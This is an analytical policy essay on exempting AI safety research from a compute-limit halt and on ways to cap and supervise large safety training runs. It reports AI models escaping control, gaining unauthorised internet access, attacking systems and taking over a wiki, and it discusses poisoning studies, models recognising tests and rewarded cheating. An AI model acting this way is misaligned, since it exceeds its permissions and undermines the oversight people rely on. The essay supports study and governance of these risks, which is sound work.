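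Scher and colleagues are closest to this position, although they expect exceptions to be rare. They set a strict default because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog without knowing where the edge is.

The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because a compute limit stops working if training methods keep improving. They worry more about sudden jumps than steady progress, because jumps may come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A safety team could make a similar discovery by accident.

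Scher and colleagues also doubt the most ambitious reason for an exemption, building AI systems that can solve alignment for us. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still has one. The drafters think the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or researchers would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones without losing control, and the drafters consider both unlikely on the face of it. They accept that the plan might work for a developer far more careful than today's, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

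An exemption for studying a model is much easier to justify than one for building an automated alignment researcher. The poisoning experiment with 130 billion parameters needs a large model, but the model doesn't have to be good at any particular task. An automated alignment researcher has to be good at AI research, so its owner could also use it to make AI more capable. The draft treaty is meant to stop development before such systems exist, so an exemption for building one would defeat its purpose.

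Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated research, but he also wants developers to get permission at each stage. He would keep the restrictions in place throughout, let a project go ahead once it met a safety standard, and adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up.

### Allowing no exemptions

Some plans for a global compute cap would exempt one international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across all kinds of mental work. Opponents of the exemption argue that the cap exists because nobody, including a consortium, knows how to build AGI safely. They say the consortium's model could escape control just as a company's could. The same objection applies to a safety team, because its good intentions do not change what its model can do.

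The opponents also think the exemption makes no sense wherever the cap is set. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it too, for projects they consider vital. If it is so high that exceeding it might be dangerous, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. And a rule without exceptions is easier to defend in public. People may accept that nobody is allowed to build something dangerous, even to cure cancer, but they are less likely to accept that a more responsible group will build it and control it for them.

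This argument doesn't account for the safety margin in a limit like the draft treaty's. Developers have already trained many models that exceed that limit, so researchers could compare the model from the proposed poisoning experiment with existing ones. The argument is much stronger against a run that would produce a model more capable than any before it.

The number of runs also matters. Suppose that each run above the limit has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

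5 runs: 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

500 runs: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A consortium doing five runs would be far safer than a free market doing 500, even if each run were just as risky. But if each run carried a 10 percent risk, five runs would carry a combined risk of 41 percent. Limiting the number of runs helps only if each one is fairly safe, and opponents of exemptions doubt that anyone can know this.

One possible reply is to supervise the consortium more closely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors and a risk team that is separate from the people managing the risks. The team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. This should make it harder for managers to ignore bad news, but the team would still need a reliable way to estimate the danger of a model unlike any before it.

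Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a more radical reason for refusing exemptions. According to Carlsmith, they think people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. If so, large safety runs would add risk and teach researchers little. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to give up on technical alignment work. He expects it would take more than a decade to enhance human brains biologically and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research.

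### Does alignment research need stronger models or more time?

A typical pause proposal in 2023 would have banned models trained with more compute than GPT-4, leaving researchers nothing much stronger to study. A halt now would leave them far more capable models, including the ones that broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026. Belrose's argument is therefore weaker against a new halt than against the one she opposed, provided that companies let safety researchers use their best models.

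Even with access to these models, researchers could not control their pre-training data, and the evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. These gaps justify some large runs, but they do not amount to a general need for stronger models.

Extra compute also cannot speed up some parts of research. Suppose solving alignment requires four discoveries, each building on the last, and each takes two years of thought and one year of experiments, for a total of 12 years. If an exemption halved the time needed for experiments, the total would still be 10 years. The exemption would save much more time if experiments made up most of the work, but nobody knows the true proportions.

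The value of two years depends on how long a halt can last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the understanding needed to end a halt safely could take decades of dedicated research. Scher and colleagues also want governments to prepare for a long halt, because five years might not be enough. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts that it could do so for decades. He worries most about algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years.

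If alignment takes decades and a halt lasts only a few years, researchers need to work faster, which is a good argument for exempting safety research from the limit. But broad exemptions could also help secret AI projects catch up sooner if an exempt team discovered a more efficient training method and it leaked.

Another option is to start the halt later, when researchers have better models to study. *Pause For Thought* calls this a "surgical pause" but notes that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close. A late halt would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people use chips as well as what they train, which requires more invasive monitoring.

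### Can reviewers recognise work that deserves an exemption?

Reviewers would have to judge whether the researchers were sincere and also predict what their project might lead to. A panel in 2017 could reasonably have approved RLHF as safety research without foreseeing its commercial uses.

Reviewers also need to see details that applicants want to keep secret. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country. A company could give a regulator a safety case (a documented argument that a project is safe enough to go ahead), and the regulator could keep it from competitors. Aviation regulators certify aircraft in a similar way without building any themselves.

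The United States and China have no neutral regulator that both would trust with their secrets. If an international panel included Chinese experts, American officials would expect any new training method they submitted to reach the Chinese government. If the two countries shared everything, the one in the lead would give up its advantage. Carlsmith thinks that sharing safety findings may cause fewer problems. A panel could therefore review the poisoning experiment easily, because its methods are already public, but would struggle to review a new kind of model from a company or government laboratory.

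Even if reviewers were honest, applicants would have a strong reason to mislead them. During a halt, an exemption would be the only legal way to train a large model, so a company with idle chips could profit from presenting its next product as a safety experiment. Belrose predicted that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. A broad exemption for safety research would give them another loophole, a serious problem for anyone who also wants a halt.

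A panel that examined each project would catch the crudest attempts to pass off other training runs as safety research. But few people understand large training runs, and many of those who do have worked for, or with, the likely applicants. A rule without exemptions would avoid this problem, because calling a run safety research would not help anyone exceed the limit. Nobody knows how common such abuse would be, since no country has yet enforced a prohibition threshold.

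### Who bears the cost of a wrong decision?

If a panel wrongly refuses an exemption, safety research slows and the benefits of safe AI arrive later. If it wrongly grants one, the worst result is a catastrophe that harms people everywhere, most of whom had no say in the decision.

Carlsmith roughly estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent a year, and supposes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove it. If exempt research shortened a halt by two years, it would avoid about 0.2 percentage points of this risk. The exempt runs would be worthwhile only if they added less risk than that in total. If there were ten runs, each would have to add less than 0.02 points on average, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe.

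The research might also make superintelligence safer when someone builds it. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by one percentage point, the ten runs could together add as much as 1.2 points of risk, or about 1 in 800 each, before the risk outweighed the benefits. The case for an exemption therefore depends much more on whether the research works than on how much time it saves.

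The answer also depends on whose interests count. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year. If safe superintelligence prevented all of those deaths, ending a halt two years earlier would be worth about 1.5 percentage points of added extinction risk for people alive today, more than seven times the earlier figure. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2026 to argue that people alive today should accept a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith objects that this ignores future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction.

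*Pause For Thought* is more pessimistic about a future without AI, and estimates a more than 50 percent chance that humanity dies out or declines severely within a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percent a year, which would make delay far riskier than in Carlsmith's example. But the essay expects these dangers to take generations to become critical, so it still supports short, carefully planned pauses.

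Nobody can estimate the danger of a training run precisely enough to distinguish a 1 in 800 risk from a 1 in 5,000 risk. The best available guide is how much harm existing models of similar ability have done. This supports narrow exceptions for experiments whose models would resemble existing ones, but it is a strong reason not to exempt everything called safety research.

An international consortium would also be dangerous even if its model never escaped, because whoever controlled the consortium could use the most capable AI in the world against everyone else. Carlsmith considers this concentration of power one of the main ways that restraining AI could do more harm than good. A team that trained a modest model to test a safeguard would gain no comparable power.

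### What evidence should change people's minds?

David Manheim, who supported a pause in the 2023 debate, concluded that the two sides disagreed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. He also thought most pessimists about alignment were open to evidence that specific systems are safe.

Supporters of broad permission should reconsider if safety researchers make good progress with existing models and small training runs, especially if their findings keep holding up in larger existing models. They should also reconsider if companies start using safety permits to develop products. But the case for larger experiments would be much stronger if several promising safeguards worked in every small experiment and then failed in the strongest existing models.

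If a panel decides case by case which safety projects may exceed the limit, its reviewers need testing. One test could give them a mix of real safety proposals and commercial projects rewritten to look like safety research. If the reviewers could not tell the two apart, their approval would mean little. The panel should also refuse more applications if approved runs almost always confirm what smaller experiments had predicted.

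People who oppose all exemptions should soften their position if researchers learn to forecast what large models can do. Teams could publish detailed predictions before training and let outsiders check them afterwards. A long record of accurate predictions would weaken the claim that nobody can know whether a larger run is safe, although predictions could still fail for an entirely new kind of model.

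Scher and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for ending the halt, which includes a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers may be unable to build such a record without studying stronger models, so anyone who opposes all exemptions should be able to say which results from permitted models would be enough. Opponents should also reconsider if the halt is visibly failing. If secret projects were about to overtake the permitted ones, refusing an exemption would no longer prevent dangerous models from being built, and it would leave safety researchers less time to prepare for them.

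## How could the scale of safety experiments be limited?

A government that lets safety researchers train large models has to decide how large the models may be and who should supervise the work. Some limits mainly keep a team from crossing a legal compute threshold by accident. Others are meant to stop training before a model becomes dangerous, which is harder because nobody can tell from a compute log what a model can do.

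### A ceiling with a margin for error

A team can avoid most accidental overruns by planning each run well below the limit. How far below depends on how wrong the plan could be. Suppose the team's estimates of compute can be 1.5 times too low, and its runs tend to grow by 1.3 times after planning. In the worst case the two errors multiply:

1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95

10²⁴ / 1.95 ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP

A team should therefore plan to use about half the limit. The team in the opening example planned to use 96 percent of it, and an extra trillion tokens pushed the run over the limit.

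This margin restricts research less than it might seem, because compute rises with the square of model size. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a team could train a model with 91 billion parameters at the full limit and one with 65 billion at the planned 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Few safety questions would require the larger model.

The team can also recover part of the margin once training has started. After the first tenth of the run, it can compare the logged operations with its estimate. If the two agree to within 5 percent, the possible error in the estimate falls from 1.5 to 1.05, and the team could safely plan for more:

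10²⁴ / (1.05 × 1.3) ≈ 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The team should find out from the regulator which operations count before the run begins, because people could still disagree about that after reading a log. It should also set its software to stop the run automatically just below the limit, so that an engineer who wants to add more data has to ask someone first.

It would be better for regulators to approve a planned amount of compute for each run and reserve the gap between the plan and the legal limit for accidents. If they lowered the limit instead, teams would soon plan right up to the lower number.

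A margin below the compute limit does not correct an error in the limit itself. Half the limit could be far too little compute to produce a dangerous model, or more than enough. Algorithmic progress also uses up the margin quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run at half the limit can match what a run at the full limit could do about seven and a half months earlier. The gap shrinks to about four and a half months if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and to about three months if it falls sixteenfold.

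The margin matters even less to a team that fine-tunes a strong model such as DeepSeek-R1. If the team planned to use 10²⁰ FLOP, it could use ten times that and still be far below the draft treaty's ceiling for post-training.

### A total budget for each project

A regulator could also cap the total compute that a project uses. The team would add up the compute used for trial runs, repeats, synthetic text and post-training, and stop when it reached the cap. This would prevent some of the accidents described earlier. For example, if different people run pre-training and reinforcement learning, counting both toward the same cap would keep either from pushing the model over the limit unnoticed.

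Researchers would probably save compute by running fewer repeats of each experiment. Souly and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train 72 models, with three runs of each set-up. With a budget of 10²³ FLOP, they would have had to drop either their largest models, which would have weakened their test of whether size matters, or their repeats, which they needed to rule out a fluke.

Total compute is a poor measure of danger, because repeating a run adds to the total without making any model stronger. A compute budget therefore needs a separate limit on the largest run. With that limit in place, the regulator could allow many repeats of an approved design.

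A stricter budget would include the compute used to train every model the team starts from or uses to generate training data. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁰ FLOP would then count as about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would draw attention to small experiments on strong models. But the budget would also cover Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on a single chip, because they started from a model that Alibaba had used so much compute to train. Regulators could avoid this by using this larger total only to decide how carefully to test a model, and applying the legal limit to the new training.

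### Growing in stages

Even with limits on compute, a model could cause harm before anyone has released it, which is known as a "lab leak". To guard against this, a team can increase the scale gradually, test the model after each step, and continue only if the results are acceptable.

The interval between tests matters a lot. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better training methods. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, set the interval at a twofold increase. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, so these intervals are examples of how to set a schedule and may not match either company's current practice.

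To extend the poisoning study to 130 billion parameters in fourfold steps of compute, a team would first train models with about 16, 33 and 65 billion parameters, because each step doubles the parameter count. These models would add a third to the compute of the final run. With twofold steps, the team would need six intermediate models, which would add nearly as much compute as the final run. The study needs models of several sizes anyway, so the team would have to train some of these even without the step limit.

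A team that needs only one large model can test checkpoints from a single run. This takes no extra training, but a partly trained model may perform worse than its finished version, so the tests could miss an ability that is about to appear.

Abilities can also develop between tests. One reading of research by Olsson and colleagues is that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerges fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every fourfold increase might fall within that range only once, whereas tests at every doubling would fall within it at least twice.

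Testing needs its own share of the compute budget. If a regulator set aside 5 percent of a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, testers would have 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 400 fine-tuning attacks like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, even on a model with 130 billion parameters. The testers would be limited by their time and skill long before they used all that compute.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

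Staged growth works only if a bad result stops the run. Near the end of an expensive experiment, researchers have strong reasons to explain a bad result away. Setting a stop rule before the run begins makes this harder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar commitments in the policies of leading AI companies to halt development if their safeguards are inadequate.

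The team in the opening example could have adopted these rules:

| What happens | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Logged compute reaches 95 percent of the limit | The software stops the run, and only the regulator can allow more training |
| A checkpoint breaks into a practice network that the team expected to defeat the finished model | Stop, restrict access to the model and call in outside testers |
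| A test score rises much faster than the team forecast | Pause until the testers can explain the jump |
| A scheduled test or the monitoring system fails | Pause until it works again |

The rule about the practice network includes a margin on capability because it stops training when the model can do something easier than the feared attack. This margin allows for abilities that the test missed or that further training would add. It is a more direct safeguard than a margin on compute, but it requires someone to know which easier task models learn before the dangerous one.

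No list of tests will be complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had not caught and that appeared when staff began using a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A stop rule should therefore let people pause a run for reasons that nobody listed beforehand.

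Outsiders should also be able to pause an experiment. Inspectors could have this power whenever a model seems too dangerous for the security around it, and the team could appeal. A model might then be acceptable in a well-isolated laboratory but not in an ordinary one.

Smaller organisations can adopt such rules without a treaty. METR has published a template policy for developers that lag behind the leading companies. Developers that adopt it commit to testing their models during development and to having strong safeguards ready before hazardous capabilities appear. A safety laboratory that fine-tunes strong open models could use much of the template unchanged.

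### How OpenAI paused and restarted training in 2026

OpenAI tried something like staged growth after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It first paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run so that it could first use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

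The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after the company introduced new safety and security requirements, including stricter isolation, wider monitoring and higher standards for alignment. Neither post gives the size of the run in FLOP or a test result that would have kept it on hold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the smaller runs could have led OpenAI to cancel the large one.

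The pauses also affected ordinary research. In August, many training and testing jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and reported great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring a model added roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run it. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when the large run restarted. Safety researchers elsewhere will probably face the same problem, because a small experiment with a strong model may need as much security as a large one.

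OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its stricter safeguards on a model's capabilities rather than a fixed amount of compute. It requires these safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for hacking. The rule covers development in the laboratory, which the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out, but it depends on the company recognising the capability in time.

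On 20 September OpenAI paused its frontier training again after another model gained unauthorised internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new arrangements on 23 October. Frontier models now train without live internet access and use saved copies of web pages instead. The company also considers a safety case before training or testing goes ahead.

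These pauses show that a company can stop its most valuable training and start it again within weeks. They are weaker evidence that the conditions for restarting were strict enough, because OpenAI set them and judged whether it had met them.

### Safety cases for training

The safety case that OpenAI now uses before training adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case covers a system in a particular setting. For a training run, the setting is the laboratory, and the team has to show that it could contain the model even if the model became more capable than expected.

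On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models gain complex new behaviour as they become more capable. It doubted that the documents could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft.

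The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures proposed in the guidelines. Developers would review their training tasks so that they did not reward cheating. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. They would keep records of what the models did in storage that nobody could alter, and a serious alert could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a team that pre-trained a large model for a filtering study would not need a safety case under them.

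Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that alignment researchers need to rethink how they write safety cases. Their paper defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Such an argument is difficult to make before a training run because the model doesn't exist yet and so can't be inspected, as an aircraft can be before it flies.

Scaling up in stages makes this difficulty more manageable. The team could use evidence from the model it has just tested to argue only that the next step is safe. If that step uses four times the compute, the team still has to make a prediction, but it extrapolates much less than it would for a run a hundred times larger.

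OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before its release. Each move expands who can use the model and what the model can access. A team worried that a new ability could appear suddenly during training would also need reviews between increases in model size.

### Approval by an independent panel

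Someone has to judge the safety case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Independent reviewers would have less reason to approve a run just to get the company a new product. They could examine the experiment's purpose, its planned compute, the laboratory's security and what would happen to the model afterwards.

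Ideally, the expert reviewers would have trained large models themselves but have no past or present ties to the applicant. For a run above the legal limit, a country might require approval from a large majority of the reviewers and from every government in the treaty. That would make approval very hard to get, which may be the intention.

If runs need approval, reviewers can correct a mistaken compute estimate or refuse a run likely to produce a model too capable for the laboratory's security. The main drawback is delay. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days to train one of their models, so a two-month review would take twelve times as long as the run. A panel could reduce the delay by approving a series of experiments at once, with a maximum size and a list of permitted changes, and reviewing only departures from the plan.

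The United States has used a similar system for dangerous pathogen research. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a less risky method could answer the same question.

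This system has not been stable. In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Safety researchers could face similar uncertainty if an AI panel's rules changed with each government.

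The question about less risky methods would work well for AI, but other parts of the comparison fail. Virologists usually start with a known virus and plan a specific change to it, whereas a team training a new model may not know which abilities to look for. Biological laboratories have recognised containment levels, with detailed rules for equipment and waste, but AI laboratories have no agreed equivalent for a model that is good at hacking. Virologists applying for approval also have less reason to disguise a product as research, because a laboratory could not sell an enhanced virus to millions of customers.

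Funding is another difference. The American reviews applied to government-funded work, so a laboratory using private money could avoid them. The 2025 order asked for a separate strategy to deal with this gap. Companies pay for most of the largest AI runs, so an AI panel would need the power to decide whether a run may go ahead, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides.

### A single supervised facility

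A government could require every safety run above a certain size to take place in one data centre. The operator would count compute the same way for every team and shut down any job that reached its limit. This is probably the most reliable way to avoid crossing a compute threshold by accident. It would not stop a model from gaining a dangerous ability, but a well-built facility could make harm less likely if that happened.

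A small facility with 1,000 H100s, running at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, would need about 58 days for one poisoning run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Souly and colleagues trained nine models at their largest size, and nine runs at the new size would occupy the facility for 17 months. Other safety teams would have to wait, or the government would have to buy many more chips.

Isolating the facility would also make daily work harder. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argued that if companies cut their data centres off from the internet, they would in effect have to move their research teams into them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. A shared facility would partly address his objection, since every team would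 bear the same burden and the government could pay for security.

The greater worry is that a single facility would hold many valuable models and unpublished methods. A thief, a corrupt official or an escaped model could do more damage there than in a small laboratory. The operator could reduce the risk by separating projects and locking away finished models. It could also refuse runs meant to produce a model stronger than any that researchers have already tested. The facility would then host controlled experiments on fairly ordinary models and be a much less attractive target.

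### A duty to use smaller or existing models

Before asking for a large run, a team could be required to show that it could not answer its question with a smaller or existing model. Tice and colleagues avoided one long run by reusing a model from O'Brien and colleagues.

Governments could make reuse easier by paying for a public library of trained models. It might include filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, with checkpoints and full records of the training data. If ten teams each needed the same unfiltered model at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, training it once would save about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Openly releasing models of this size would be reasonable, but larger or deliberately harmful ones might need to stay in a secure facility.

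A duty to minimize new training prevents accidental overruns by making large runs less common, but its effect on dangerous capabilities is less clear. A new model with 7 billion parameters may be much weaker than an existing open model, so a team that chose the existing model to save compute could end up with something more dangerous. The duty should instead require the least capable model that can answer the research question, even if that model needs more new training.

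It is also hard to know when a smaller model is enough. Rathi and Radford found that their filter worked much better as models grew, so a reviewer who had seen only the smallest ones could easily have rejected a larger test as unnecessary. The team could train a short series of small models and publish a forecast for the next size. If plausible explanations of the results predict different outcomes in a larger model, the team has a good reason to train it. If they all predict the same outcome, the reviewers could ask for a better experiment first.

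### What should happen after an overshoot?

Even a careful team might exceed a limit, so the rules should make the next steps easy to follow. The team should halt training as soon as it notices, but keep the checkpoints, logs and code, which investigators need to find out whether the overshoot was an accident.

A team that has passed only a compute limit can often undo most of the effect. The team in the opening example had planned to stop at 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If it saved a checkpoint at that point, it could give up the later versions and continue its research with the model it originally declared. On a literal reading of the draft treaty, the extra operations would still count, because the chips did them. But a regulator could take into account that the team had gained nothing from the overrun.

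Going back to an earlier checkpoint is less useful when a model has gained a dangerous ability, because the earlier version may have the ability too. The team should first secure the model's weights (its parameters) by finding every copy, cutting the model off from the internet and allowing only approved testers to run it. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes, so a thief could carry it out on a memory stick. Someone outside the team should then decide whether to delete the model or keep it for study.

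Prompt reporting matters most if other laboratories are about to try the same method. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. The same rule makes sense for overshoots, since a harmless one may still reveal a mistake that others could repeat.

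OpenAI's record also suggests that developers should not decide for themselves which incidents to report. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, but did not disclose the takeover because it did not consider it a security incident. A law could set clearer triggers for reporting, such as any run above its approved compute or any model that meets a stop rule. The developer should also have to tell anyone its model has affected. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

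People will hesitate to report a mistake if doing so could end their careers. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers, but it also presumes that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence, so a researcher who discovered an 8 percent overrun might say nothing. The United States handles this better in aviation, where a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential system within ten days, although accidents and crimes are excluded.

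A similar rule for AI training could protect a team that stops training, reports quickly and hands over its records. It should also protect an employee who reports a suspected overrun against the team's wishes, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The protection should not cover anyone who hid the problem or planned to exceed the limit. A laboratory that kept making the same mistake should lose its permission to train.

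### Comparing the options

Planning runs at half the compute limit and setting an automatic stop would prevent most accidental overruns with little burden, so every team near a threshold should do both. For a model that may be stronger than those already tested, it matters more to increase the scale in stages and give an outside party the power to stop the run. The more burdensome options seem justified mainly for runs of that kind.

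| Option | Protection against passing a compute limit | Protection against a dangerous model | Main cost to research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with a margin | Strong, if the counting rules are clear | Weak | Somewhat smaller models | The limit itself may be in the wrong place |
| Total project budget | Strong, especially for work in several stages | Weak without a separate ceiling on the largest run | Fewer repeats and sizes | Total compute is a poor measure of danger |
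| Staged growth with stop rules | Moderate | The most direct, if the tests are good | Extra models, testing and pauses | An ability may appear between tests or escape them |
| Independent panel | Good | Moderate, since reviewers must predict abilities | Delay | Few qualified and independent reviewers |
| Single supervised facility | Very strong | Limits the harm more than the ability | Queues and less convenient work | Many valuable models in one place |
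| Smaller or existing models first | Good, because fewer teams need large runs | Mixed, since existing models may be stronger | Effects that appear only in large models | Hard to know when a smaller model is enough |
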